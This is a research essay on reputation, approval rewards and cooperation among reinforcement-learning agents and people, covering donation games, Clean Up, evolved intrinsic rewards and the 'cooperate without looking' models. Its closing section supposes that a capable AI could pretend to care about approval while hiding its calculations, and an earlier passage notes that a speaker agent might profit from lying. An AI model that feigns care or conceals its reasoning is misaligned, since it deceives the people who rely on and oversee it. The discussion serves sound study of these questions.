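An agent in this setting may learn to refuse outsiders because refusing them doesn't hurt its reputation, not because it wants them to do badly. It could show spite only by giving up some of its own payoff to harm an outsider, which the donation game doesn't allow.

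### Agents that learn to judge

A group with no central authority also has to learn how to assign reputations. Anastassacos and colleagues tested this by having a randomly chosen third agent judge each encounter, with no reward for judging well. Learners trained only on their own payoffs ended up refusing to cooperate with one another, which made reputations useless as a guide to behaviour. Even when planted agents made up half the population, the learners cooperated only 30 percent of the time. Adding the introspective reward raised cooperation to 80 percent, and in 75 percent of cases the agents settled on image scoring as their rule for assigning reputations.

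Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Every agent had one neural network for choosing whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours. In the main version of their method, LR2, an agent's reputation scales its reward, so training directly rewards a good reputation. They also trained a version in which agents could see reputations, but the network that chose whether to cooperate was rewarded only with the agent's own game payoffs.

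The table shows the share of cooperative actions after training in two versions of the game. Mutual cooperation always gave each agent 1 and mutual defection 0. In the mild version, a lone defector got 1.1 and a lone cooperator got −0.1, which makes it a donation game with a benefit 11 times the cost. In the harsher version, these payoffs were 1.3 and −0.3, so the benefit was about 4.3 times the cost.

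| What the agents had | Mild game | Harsher game |
|---|---|---|
| No reputations, own payoff | 0% | 0% |
| Visible reputations, own payoff | 95% | 0% |
| Reputations that also scale the reward | 100% | 98% |

The middle row is the best evidence here that visible reputations can be enough for cooperation when helping only slightly reduces the helper's payoff. The cooperating agents received no reward for their reputations, although the rating networks had a separate objective that discouraged disagreement with other raters. In the harsher game, seeing reputations made no difference.

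The COOPER method relies more heavily on game payoffs. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten agents a private rating, between −1 and 1, of every other agent. An agent first combines its ratings with those of its neighbours in a social network, then chooses an action, and afterwards revises its rating of the partner it has just played. Game payoffs train all three steps, and the reward includes no term for being well regarded.

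Song and colleagues describe this as learning entirely from environment rewards. The reward does come only from the environment, but their training procedure also pulls each agent's ratings towards the average of its neighbours'. This makes it easier for the agents to agree on who is good, which was one of the problems the Q-learners failed to overcome in 2021. It does not increase the payoff from helping.

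In the donation game, COOPER agents learned to cooperate with one another on every kind of network tested, while standard learners without reputations ended up defecting. Cooperation was highest on networks where a few agents have many connections and most have few. In the Coin Game, the improvement was only moderate.

Some of this cooperation may be ordinary reciprocity between pairs. With only ten agents, the same partners meet repeatedly, and each agent bases its ratings partly on its last two encounters with the partner. Song and colleagues found that cooperation dropped sharply when agents could not share ratings, and did not emerge at all when they could not use their own encounters.

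When every agent was connected to every other, agents tended to refuse partners they had previously cooperated with and help partners they had previously refused. The rule that emerged looks more like taking turns than rewarding good behaviour, and it is quite different from the leading eight.

### When reputation changes the reward itself

In August 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, reported a model of 10,000 Q-learners on a grid in which cooperating raises an agent's reputation and defecting lowers it. They present reputation as information that shapes learning, and the payoffs of the game stay the same throughout. But the agents learn from a different quantity:

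reward = (1 − r) × own payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff

Here r is the average reputation of the agent's neighbours, from 0 to 1. Whenever r is above zero, the reward includes other agents' outcomes, so the agent is no longer trained only on its own payoff. The agents also can't see reputations, only how many agents in their neighbourhood are cooperating, including themselves.

In this game a lone defector gets 1 + d and a lone cooperator gets −d, so cooperating with a neighbour lowers an agent's own payoff by d and raises the neighbour's by 1 + d. Zhao and colleagues estimate that cooperating raises the agent's reward once r exceeds 4d/(1 + 5d), which is about 0.54 at d = 0.42. At r = 0, where the agent learns from its own payoff alone, cooperating never raises its reward within a single round. In the simulations, populations could reach full cooperation at values of d up to 0.42,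 but cooperation collapsed abruptly somewhat above that. At d = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80 percent cooperation and others with almost none.

An agent's own reputation can still benefit it indirectly, by giving its neighbours more reason to care about others' payoffs. But the cooperation depends on that added concern for others, and the model doesn't show that selfish agents will cooperate to protect their reputations.

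### Losing partners

In all these experiments, agents meet at random or through a fixed network. If agents can choose their partners, one with a bad record may lose more than a single act of help, because others may avoid it altogether.

Suppose that two partners help each other in every round, so that each gains b − c = 2. An agent that refuses once saves 1 point. With probability q the news gets out, and nobody chooses that agent for the next k rounds. Its expected loss is

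q(b − c)(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)

With γ = 0.9, exclusion for one round deters refusal only if q is above 0.56. This threshold is higher than the earlier 0.37 because an agent without a partner also keeps the payoff it would have given up by helping. The threshold falls to about 0.21 if exclusion lasts three rounds. If exclusion is permanent, it falls to about 0.06, so a selfish agent may have reason to behave well even when others are very unlikely to find out.

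Partner choice also avoids the weakness of image scoring. An agent can pass over a partner with a bad record without refusing anyone help, so its own record stays clean. It also gains by choosing someone more likely to help. Selfish agents can therefore enforce good behaviour by looking for good partners, but only if there are helpful agents to choose from.

Zhao and colleagues mention earlier models in which individuals keep their links to neighbours with good reputations, and clusters of cooperators grow as a result. These individuals imitate others instead of learning from their own rewards, so the models support the general logic but don't show that reinforcement learners would discover it.

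### Do these agents care who is watching?

Song and colleagues put one COOPER agent into a group where two agents helped everyone, two helped only partners with a high enough reputation, and five played tit-for-tat but refused partners whose reputation fell too low. The COOPER agent cooperated at a high rate with the seven whose help depended on its behaviour, and slightly less with the two unconditional helpers. Song and colleagues interpret this as exploitation, limited because defecting every time would have damaged the agent's reputation with the others. This behaviour is consistent with cooperating as an investment rather than out of altruism, since an altruist would have no reason to treat the most generous partners worse.

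Simpler agents may not represent their observers at all. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners choose actions based on two inputs, their own reputation and their partner's, and treat a partner whose reputation they can't see as good. If all records vanished after training and their Q-tables stayed fixed, the agents would treat every partner as good and keep helping. They would stop only if training resumed and they learned that refusing no longer reduced their later payoffs. Like the tit-for-tat policies in the previous section, these agents help out of habit, cued by a reputation label, even though they learned to help because it improved their reputation and so their payoffs.

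An audience can itself affect what a trained agent does only if the agent can tell whether anyone is watching. Suppose the agent could see, before each decision, how likely its next partner was to hear about that decision. With the numbers used above, it would maximize its own payoff by helping when that chance was above 0.37 and refusing otherwise. Such an agent would respond to an audience, as Andreoni and Bernheim's dictators did, but it would refuse to help in front of any observer who could neither affect its later payoff nor tell anyone who could.

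## A reward for good standing

A designer can make even a powerless observer matter to an agent by writing concern for reputation into the reward. Suppose that good standing in the donation game earns a donor m points on the spot. With the symbols of the previous section, helping then pays when

m + qγb > c

With m = 2 and c = 1, helping increases the agent's total reward even if q or γ is zero and a good reputation never brings the agent any help. The agent no longer has to learn that a good reputation is useful later, because it is rewarded for that reputation as soon as it helps. In Ren and colleagues' harsher game, a reward of this kind raised cooperation from zero to almost full.

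In these experiments, the designer builds in the agents' concern for reputation. The results can therefore show how that concern affects a group, but not that agents trained on their own payoff would develop it.

### Keeping up with the group

The most detailed example comes from Google DeepMind. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, compared trained agents with people in Clean Up, the game with the river and the orchard. Hughes and colleagues reworked the study in 2025, with the same data and a more cautious interpretation. Their agents learn independently, each from the reward

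r = rₑ − α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here rₑ is the reward from the game, mostly for apples, c is the agent's own recent contribution, and c̄ is the group's average contribution. The first penalty applies when the agent has cleaned less than average, and the second when it has cleaned more. An agent's contribution rises by 1 for each step it spends cleaning and shrinks by 3 percent at every step, so the credit for cleaning the river halves about every 23 steps. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own β, between 0.16 and 0.20.

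In a group whose average contribution is 3, an agent with α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, the midpoints of those ranges, has a reputation term of −2.7 if it contributes 2, zero if it contributes 3, and −0.18 if it contributes 4. One step of cleaning would raise the agent's contribution from 2 to almost 3 and immediately remove most of the penalty, whereas the resulting apples grow later and another agent may collect them. The term thus avoids the delay that makes Clean Up so hard for ordinary independent learners.

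Hughes and colleagues base the design on competitive altruism, the idea that individuals try to look more generous than their peers. However, the formula penalizes getting ahead as well as falling behind, so an agent does best on this term by matching the group. The penalty for falling behind is 15 times the penalty for getting ahead by the same amount.

The formula also contains no observer, so an agent's contribution goes up when it cleans, whether or not another agent can see it. The term closely resembles the inequity aversion of the 2018 experiments, with cleaning in place of apples. A designer who wanted agents to dislike shirking, seen or unseen, could have written the same formula, so calling it a motive for reputation is an interpretation.

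### People and agents side by side

For the human experiment, Hughes and colleagues recruited 120 people through University College London and put them in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups started with the anonymous condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a distinct colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar.

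For the simulation, they trained 120 agents per condition for 100 million steps each. They then fixed the weights, divided each population into 24 groups of five, and ran seven episodes per group. The table gives averages for a whole group in one episode.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
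| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Episodes were twice as long for people, and apples and waste appeared at different rates, so the useful comparison is between the identifiable and anonymous conditions within each group. All the differences were statistically significant and went the same way for people and agents, but they were much larger for agents. Identifiability raised cleaning by 18 percent among people and 41 percent among agents, and points by 25 and 78 percent. Hughes and colleagues conclude that anonymity destroys cooperation. That is strong wording for the human result, because people still did 85 percent as much cleaning when they could not tell one another apart.

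The turn-taking score measures how evenly players rotate into the river. It is 0 if one player takes every turn and 1 if four other turns always pass before the same player returns. The territoriality score measures how little their cleaning areas overlap. Hughes and colleagues report that people and agents both solved the game by taking turns rather than dividing up the river.

This looks right for the agents, but the evidence is thinner for the people. Five players who entered the river equally often but in random order would score about 0.59 on turn-taking, and the identifiable human groups scored only slightly higher. Players who share the work unequally would score below 0.59 by chance, so people may have rotated somewhat more than this comparison suggests. In a statistical analysis of how identifiability raised group earnings, turn-taking accounted for 47 percent of the effect among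 agents and 29 percent among people.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easy to learn because a player in the orchard who sees a cleaner leave the river soon finds fewer apples. Keeping to separate territories also works, but learners that start by moving at random will almost never do it long enough to find that out. The reward formula may also encourage turn-taking, since credit for cleaning fades within a few dozen steps, so an agent that has been picking apples for a while falls behind and has a new reason to go back to the river.

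### What anonymity changed

In the identifiable condition, others could see how much a human player cleaned, and the player could see how much the others cleaned. Someone who cares about appearances would clean more because of the first change, while someone who is willing to work only if others do might clean more because of the second. Players could also give up 4 points to fine another player 40, and free-riders are easier to fine when everyone has a different colour, so cleaning could also be an investment in avoiding fines.

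Questionnaire responses support the idea that appearances mattered. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that they had worried about what others thought of their cleaning. The average was 4.03 in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. These ratings do not show how much of the extra cleaning the worry caused.

For the agents, Hughes and colleagues created anonymity by adding heavy noise to the contribution levels that the agents received as input. The agents compute their reputation term from that input, so the noise would make that term noisy as well. Both populations therefore had the reputation motive, but the anonymous one had worse information. The study includes no population without the motive, and the evidence that it is needed comes from earlier failures of purely self-interested agents in Clean Up.

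Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity should not affect other built-in motives that produce cooperation in Clean Up, such as inequity aversion, because those motives don't depend on who is who. But their own formula doesn't depend on identity either, since it needs only an average and the agent's own level. Anonymity hurts it by adding noise, and similar noise in the figures that an inequity-averse agent receives might well hurt that agent too.

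The comparison also doesn't test what agents do once the observer is removed, because each population played only in the condition it had trained in. A closer test would take agents from the identifiable condition, give them the same information as before, and hide their actions from everyone else. Judging by the formula, they should keep cleaning.

Hughes and colleagues caution that other kinds of model might also reproduce the human pattern, and that concern for reputation may not be what makes people cooperate in Clean Up. The main text of the 2021 preprint does not include this caveat. They also acknowledge assuming that everybody already knows that cleaning is what counts. The agents receive a measure of cleaning as an input, so they do not have to work out which behaviour deserves credit.

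It is also unclear what the trained agents want. By the end of training, the reputation penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues infer that the reputation term is not a pure taste for altruism and mainly helps the population discover that cleaning works. They may be right, but small penalties are weak evidence, because a driver who never speeds for fear of fines pays none. Removing the term and continuing to train would show whether the agents go on cleaning for apples alone.

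The motive also originates outside the simulation. Hughes and colleagues suggest two ways generosity might benefit a player. Others may do favours to keep a generous player in the group, or generosity that requires sacrifice may signal an individual's quality, as a peacock's tail does. Their agents, whose groups form at random, get neither benefit. The reputation term takes the place of those benefits, much as the "Approval Reward" in *Social drives 1* gives people an immediate reason to want to be liked.

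### A reward based on what peers actually saw

A newer design, from Wu and Silva's *Gossip Agents* (2026), includes observers' opinions in the reward. Agents form opinions of one another from what they see and, in some versions, share them with neighbours. An agent's reputation is the average of its peers' opinions over recent observations and ranges from −1 to 1. Its reward at each step is its game payoff plus its reputation. Unseen good deeds earn nothing extra, so this design comes closer than the Clean Up formula to rewarding an agent for being well regarded.

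In Wu and Silva's prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents play in randomly drawn groups of five. Defecting always earns an agent 1 point more per round than cooperating. But when the rest of the group cooperates, a steady cooperator's reputation approaches 1 and a steady defector's approaches −1, which makes a difference of 2 points per round in the extra reward. Cooperating therefore earns more in the long run, even if no other agent responds to reputations. The agents learned to cooperate in about 95 percent of rounds, and how far their opinions spread made little difference. Agents with neither reputations nor the extra reward defected consistently.

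That comparison changes both the information and the reward, so it can't show which one produced the cooperation. Judging by the arithmetic, the reward alone would probably have been enough.

Wu and Silva also tried the design in Harvest, where overpicking stops the apples from growing back. Agents averaged more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 without reputations. Under the assessment rule, it is bad to eat one of the last apples in view or to fire a beam that temporarily removes an agent in good standing from play. Firing at an agent in bad standing carries no penalty. When all agents shared their opinions, they aimed more of their shots at agents in bad standing, and the apples were divided less equally. A reward for good standing therefore encourages whatever the assessment rule counts as good, including harm to agents in bad standing.

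### Influence without approval

An agent can affect others without their thinking well of it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. After each action, the agent considers the other actions it could have taken and estimates how its partner would have responded to each. Averaging these responses gives the partner's expected behaviour if the partner ignored the agent. The influence reward is how much the partner's actual action probabilities differ from that average, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero if the agent made no difference.

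Suppose a partner would, on average, clean half the time and pick apples the other half. The influence reward is 0.37 whether the agent's action raises the chance of cleaning to 90 percent or lowers it to 10 percent, so the formula does not distinguish encouraging a partner to clean from discouraging it.

Even so, groups that included agents with this reward earned more in Clean Up and Harvest than groups of standard learners. In one Clean Up group, the rewarded agent learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple. A partner could therefore learn from the agent's movements that there was an apple outside the partner's field of view, and this information influenced the partner to change course.

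Jaques and colleagues warn that influence need not be cooperative, and that results may depend on the environment and on how heavily the reward weighs influence. They found it safer to reward influence only through messages. Listeners' actions earned only game rewards, so listeners had no reason to heed a useless message, and agents who were more influenced by messages tended to earn more. The speaker still had no stake in the listener's success. Its messages had to be useful because the listener would otherwise ignore them, and Jaques and colleagues note that lying might benefit the speaker if the two never met again.

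### Caring about one observer's belief

None of these rewards represents what an observer currently thinks and how an action would change it. Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *Taking others for granted*, built a model that does, and used it to explain people's choices. It plans each choice from motives that are already in place, with no training by reward. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the Clean Up formula, the actor's utility for an action a is

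U(a) = s · R_self(a) + k · R_other(a) − d · D(a)

Here s is the weight the actor gives to its own gain, k the weight it gives to the other's gain, and d the weight it gives to appearances. The observer doesn't know k and tries to infer it from the actor's actions. D(a) is the divergence between what the observer would believe about k after seeing action a and what the actor wants it to believe. Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for any shift in a partner's behaviour, whereas this actor wants to move the observer's belief towards a particular target. The k term is an other-regarding motive and the d term an observer-focused one, so the model can represent an altruist, an approval-seeker or any mixture of the two.

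An actor that cares only about itself and appearances should help less when the observer already thinks well of it, when the observer's opinion is fixed, or when nobody is watching, because in each case no available action would improve the observer's opinion much.

Btesh and colleagues tested this on 99 people. Each participant was on the way to a work meeting and had to decide whether to deliver an item for a computer-controlled character. Delivering it openly made them later for the meeting than any other choice. They could also take an ambiguous route, with or without making the delivery, or openly skip the delivery and arrive on time. The character could see the road but not whether the item arrived.

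Participants delivered 50 percent of the time for trusting characters, 79 percent for neutral ones and 77 percent for distrustful ones. They delivered 79 percent of the time if the character changed its mind easily and 63 percent if it never did. They gave more weight to being on time when the character was absent. The full model explained 62 percent of the variation in choices. It explained 25 percent without the term for appearances and 54 percent without the term for the other's gain.

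The character could not return a favour, so within the game participants had reason to want its good opinion only for its own sake. That makes the result better evidence of an approval-seeking motive than Andreoni and Bernheim's, although participants may have brought habits from a world where good opinions bring other benefits. Being late also had no real consequence for them, since everyone received the same fee.

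The finding about trusting characters has another possible explanation. In the model, the observer updates its belief about k by the rule

new belief ∝ old belief × exp(k · R_other(a))

Suppose an observer gives a 10 percent chance to k = 1, 20 percent to k = 0 and 70 percent to k = −1. An open delivery, worth 4 to the recipient, raises the chance of k = 1 to 96 percent. An open refusal is worth 0, which makes the exponential 1 for every k, so the observer's belief doesn't change. The characters followed this rule during a practice phase, and participants saw the characters' faces after every choice, so they could have learned that a trusting character stays trusting when they let it down. Btesh and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned which route suited which character without reasoning about beliefs.

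The model also explained some people's behavior much better than others'. Btesh and colleagues sorted participants into two groups of almost equal size, and the model explained 76 percent of the variation in the first and 22 percent in the second. People in the second group responded more to how firmly the character held its opinion, and they made the least effort for characters that distrusted them and would never change their minds.

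## Whether selection for self-interest can produce a social reward

The designers in the previous section added a concern for reputation to the reward because they wanted cooperation. The human reward system had no designer. It came from natural selection, which kept whatever drives helped people leave descendants, yet many people seem to value the welfare and good opinion of others as ends in themselves. Selection for self-interest alone may therefore be able to produce a reward that is not self-interested.

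Researchers can study this question with two nested loops. In the inner loop, each agent learns by reinforcement from its own reward function. In the outer loop, a selection process scores the trained agents on some measure of success, called fitness. It copies the reward functions of the fittest agents with small random changes and discards the rest. Fitness can depend only on the agent's own payoff. The reward function that survives may still include an intrinsic reward for other agents' gains, and the inner loop will then reinforce helping even when it lowers the agent's own payoff.

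### When a generous reward survives

Suppose agents play the donation game once with each partner, with b = 3 and c = 1, and learn from

reward = own payoff + α × partner's payoff

Suppose helping takes c = 1 point from the helper and gives its partner b = 3 points, and an agent's reward is its own payoff plus α times its partner's. Helping then changes the agent's reward by αb − c, so the agent learns to help if α is above 1/3. Let some agents have α = 1/2, which makes them helpers, and the rest α = 0, which makes them refusers. If a fraction x of the population helps and partners meet at random, a helper's average payoff is 3x − 1 and a refuser's is 3x. Refusers always average 1 point more, so selection on own payoff removes the generous reward however common it was at the start.

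The result can change if helpers tend to meet helpers. Suppose each agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A helper's chance of receiving help is then higher than a refuser's by r, an advantage worth rb. The generous reward spreads if rb > c, which here means r > 1/3. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule and usually apply it to relatives, who tend to share the genes that make them help.

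An experimenter can also link the agents' fitness directly by selecting agents on the average payoff of their pair. An act of help then raises that average by (b − c)/2 = 1 point, so the generous reward spreads even among random partners. But the outer loop no longer selects for individual self-interest.

### Evolving rewards in Clean Up and Harvest

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried all three arrangements with a population of 50 agents, which played Clean Up and Harvest in groups of five. Besides its points from the game, each agent received an intrinsic reward computed by a neural network with two hidden nodes. The network's inputs were the recent points of all five players, weighted so that the effect of an apple halved about every 27 steps. In another version, the inputs were estimates of each player's future points.

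The inner loop trained the agents on game points and intrinsic reward together. The outer loop measured fitness in game points alone: apples minus the penalties for "tagging", a move that takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from its target. It copied the fitter reward networks and occasionally made small changes to their weights. It also copied the policies that successful agents had learned, so new agents, unlike newborn animals, did not have to learn from scratch.

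When Wang and colleagues did not assign partners at random, they ranked the agents by cooperativeness and grouped those of similar rank. In Clean Up, the ranking depended on how long an agent had cleaned in its last episode. In Harvest, agents that had earned less than their group's average ranked higher. In the shared arrangement, all five players in an episode used the same reward network, which was selected based on the whole group's points, while policies were still selected based on individual points.

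| Reward network | Partners | What selected the network | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | 0 points | 400 points |
| None | Of similar cooperativeness | – | As without matching | As without matching |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own points | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| One per agent | Of similar cooperativeness | The agent's own points | Very high | Very high |
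| Shared by the group | Random | The group's points | Very high | Very high |

The points in the first row are group totals. A Harvest group earns 400 by picking all the apples as fast as it can. The successful arrangements did about as well as the inequity-averse reward that Hughes and colleagues wrote by hand. These results are for networks that used recent earnings. Networks that used estimates of future earnings did worse and were less stable, probably because they were of little use until the agents learned to estimate well.

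Matching agents by cooperativeness had no effect without a reward network. This is likely because an agent that cleans in one episode gets more cooperative partners only in the next, while the inner loop credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. The outer loop compares agents over many episodes, so selection there can reflect this benefit and favour a reward function that makes cleaning immediately rewarding.

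The matched agents with their own reward networks come closest to showing that selfish selection can produce a social reward, since each was selected for the points it earned itself. But the experimenters supplied an honest and up-to-date measure of who was cooperating, which Wang and colleagues note is not normally available in these games. The shared networks needed no such measure, but they were selected for the group's success. Within a group, a generous network couldn't lose out to a selfish one, because all five players had the same network.

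The successful shared networks differed between the games. In Clean Up, one of the two hidden nodes had almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two nodes had strong and opposite effects. Such a network can reward an agent when others eat moderately and penalise it when they eat too much, which may have stopped the groups from exhausting the apples.

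These rewards concern other agents' earnings, and none of the network's inputs describes what anyone thinks of the agent, so the experiment bears on other-regarding motives and not on observer-focused ones. It shows which reward evolved, but not what the trained agents would do without it. Their policies received the latest intrinsic reward as an input, so the agents might have stopped cooperating if that signal were removed.

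The agents also had perfect knowledge of everyone's earnings. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing this with noisier signals that an agent could see for itself, such as a smile or a frown.

### A reward for approval in people

According to the hypothesis of an innate "Approval Reward", a smile or a frown may itself act as a reward or a punishment for people. The hypothesis assumes that the human brain learns by reinforcement from an innate reward function, which makes pain bad and makes food good when a person is hungry. Part of that function responds to how other people feel about us, so it feels good when a friend or someone we admire seems pleased with us and bad when they seem displeased. The hypothesis adds that this reward generalises to imagined situations, so picturing a friend's reaction brings a weaker version of the same feeling.

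If this is right, a single source of reward could explain much of social behaviour. People seek credit and avoid blame. They want others to admire them, which looks like status-seeking from the outside. They follow the norms of people they look up to, so a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. They can even take pride in following a norm when alone, because they can imagine an approving audience. Knowing that nobody will find out doesn't necessarily remove this pride, just as knowing that a spider can't escape a sealed box doesn't necessarily remove the fear of it.

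This complicates the first test in the opening section, where the approval-seeker stopped helping once nobody could learn who had helped. A person who gets approval from an imagined observer may keep helping, at least for a while, and look like an altruist. Changing what the person believes others approve of would still distinguish them from an altruist.

The hypothesis is speculative, since it depends on groups of neurons that neuroscientists have yet to identify. It also needs an explanation of why selection would favour such a reward. A perfect planner could gain allies by pretending to care about their approval, and stop pretending whenever that served it better. It would do at least as well as an agent that really cared, and often better.

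The usual reply is that people are not perfect planners, especially when young. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even when they know the consequences. Similarly, someone who wants approval for its own sake will sometimes pursue it where it brings no benefit, but won't miss out on allies by failing to plan ahead.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, adds that approval and disapproval make learning safer and faster. Learning from experience that a mushroom is poisonous can be fatal, while a scolding only hurts a child's feelings. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the seed, the soil, the weather or the technique, but an experienced onlooker can object to a bad technique immediately. Social feedback thus helps with delayed outcomes, which also make Clean Up hard for independent learners.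 The paper also notes that early nomadic foragers could own very little, so a good reputation may have been their most valuable possession.

This explanation works only if the people who approve and disapprove have some interest in teaching the learner well. A father has little reason to teach his child bad farming, but a rival might have one. The paper also allows for approval becoming rewarding through general learning and upbringing, with selection acting on that process. The reward would then be less directly innate than the Approval Reward hypothesis assumes.

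Punishment is harder to explain. If people already know that those who punish dishonesty tend to value honesty, someone can win approval from honest people by punishing a liar. But if nobody has seen this pattern, nobody has reason to expect approval for punishing, and the pattern can't begin. Some other motive must therefore start the practice, and approval can at most sustain it. One plausible explanation is that people get angry with those who make their lives worse, and onlookers learn to read the anger as a sign of what the angry person values. After that, people can punish to win approval.

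### Did evolution succeed in making people want status?

A related argument uses status to challenge the common view that selection can only give people desires for things close to the senses, such as sweet tastes or sexual pleasure. This view is one explanation for why people use contraception and rarely set out to maximise their descendants, even though natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves. Such desires once went along with reproductive success, but no longer do so reliably.

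Status doesn't seem to fit this explanation, because its markers vary widely between cultures. People can pursue it through money, military success or technical skill, and may follow a career plan for decades. They even compete for prestige on internet forums, where they never see one another's faces. Sexual attraction seems less flexible, since learning that an attractive person is infertile usually doesn't make them less attractive. According to this argument, selection somehow linked an abstract goal to people's ability to plan, and that goal survived the move to modern life remarkably well.

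One objection is that status may look like a well-defined goal only in hindsight. If people had evolved to compete for something else, we might be calling that "status" instead. When someone chooses between working late and seeing friends, status-seeking can explain either choice after the fact. The idea makes some predictions, because most actions wouldn't raise a person's status at all, but we often can't use it to predict which of the remaining actions they will choose.

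People may also pursue status without having a concept of it. Suppose a boy wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and also dreams of becoming a film star. Both may appeal to him because he imagines people liking him, although he has never connected the two. A reward for feeling liked, together with general learning and planning, could therefore lead people to seek status without selection having to produce an abstract goal of status. This would also explain why people seek status on internet forums, since being liked online can feel rewarding too.

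Even if people do have a single goal of status, it arose as a by-product of selection for reproductive success, which it helped. A careful version of the argument is only that selection can sometimes produce a long-term abstract goal. That is still striking, but it is limited reassurance for a designer who wants an agent to have one particular goal, not just a stable one.

### Cooperating without looking at the cost

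An unconditional motive may also be useful because other people can recognise it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) begins by observing that we trust a colleague who immediately agrees to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. Its envelope game shows how such trust can make it worthwhile to cooperate without calculating.

In each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing the amount she would gain by defecting. She decides whether to open it and then whether to cooperate. Player 2 sees both choices and either ends or continues the relationship. If player 2 continues, there is another round with probability *w*. Cooperating gives player 1 *a* points and player 2 *b* points. Defecting gives player 1 a low payoff *L* with probability *p* and a high payoff *H* otherwise, and gives player 2 a negative payoff *d*. Some of these letters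 differ from the original ones to avoid confusion with the donation game.

In this example, a = 1, b = 1, d = −20, L = 2, H = 30, p = 0.9 and w = 0.9. Cooperating in every round is worth a/(1 − w) = 10 points to player 1. The average temptation is only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 points, so a player who never looks has no reason to defect. A player who looks will want to defect when she finds the large temptation, which is worth 30 points. The table shows player 1's expected total for each combination of strategies.

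| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 leaves if she looks or defects | Player 2 leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 10 | 10 |
| Look and always cooperate | 1 | 10 |
| Look and cooperate only if the temptation is low | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Always defect | 4.8 | 4.8 |

A calculating player does best if her partner tolerates looking. But she costs that partner 1.1 points per round on average, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so he does better to leave. Against a partner who leaves when she looks, cooperating without looking is the best strategy. It is an equilibrium if

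a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H

Looking and always cooperating is an equilibrium only if a/(1 − w) is at least H. With the numbers above, a/(1 − w) is 10, which is more than 4.8 but less than H, which is 30, so cooperation can last only if player 1 doesn't look.

To test whether this behaviour could evolve, Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking and others on constant defection. Cooperation without looking can persist even if some partners tolerate looking, as long as enough others leave. With the numbers above, at least 63 percent of partners must leave when player 1 looks, or the opportunist's average payoff exceeds 10.

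The relationship does not have to be repeated. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, let player 2 see whether player 1 has looked and then decide whether to give her a single chance to cooperate or defect. If he leaves, both get 0. Unlike in the repeated game, a low temptation now pays less than cooperating, so an informed player 1 cooperates when the temptation is low. She cooperates without looking when

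(H − a)/(H − L) ≤ p < −d/(b − d)

Here d is player 2's payoff when player 1 gives in to the high temptation. If a = b = 1, L = 0, H = 3 and d = −9, player 1 benefits from not looking when p is at least 2/3 but below 0.9. When p is 0.9 or higher, large temptations are rare enough for player 2 to accept a partner who looks. When p is below 2/3, player 1 would defect even without looking, so player 2 leaves. Player 1 therefore benefits from not looking when betrayal is occasionally tempting and would greatly harm player 2.

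Hoffman and colleagues also describe a version of the repeated game in which player 1 can look to learn how likely she is to meet her partner again. They suggest that people may have evolved or learned not to consider who is watching, so that others can trust them even when nobody is watching. Selection for the benefits of a good reputation would then produce someone who helps in private. They call this authentic altruism, but the model doesn't distinguish an altruist from a habitual helper, because both ignore the cost and the help in the model is never useless to the recipient.

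The model is only a partial answer to the objection about the perfect planner. A planner that insists on weighing every temptation loses its partner's trust, but one that understands the game could choose never to look, even if it cared about no one. Evolution may have led to the same behavior by making it feel wrong to look.

The argument also depends on partners being able to tell who has looked. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people who deliberate take longer to respond, have wider pupils, and sometimes blush or stammer. But a player who could look in secret would earn 20.5 points in the example above, twice as much as an honest cooperator, while her partner would lose 5.8 on average. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show that people can't learn to display love while still weighing what they stand to lose.

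### Would an approval reward work in a very capable AI?

Both explanations for why selection favoured caring over pretending may apply less to a very capable AI. It might plan well enough to benefit from approval without wanting it for its own sake, and it might hide its calculations from the people it deals with. Selection could then favour a system that pretends to care. Designers could still give an AI an approval reward, because they can choose a reward that selection would not favour.

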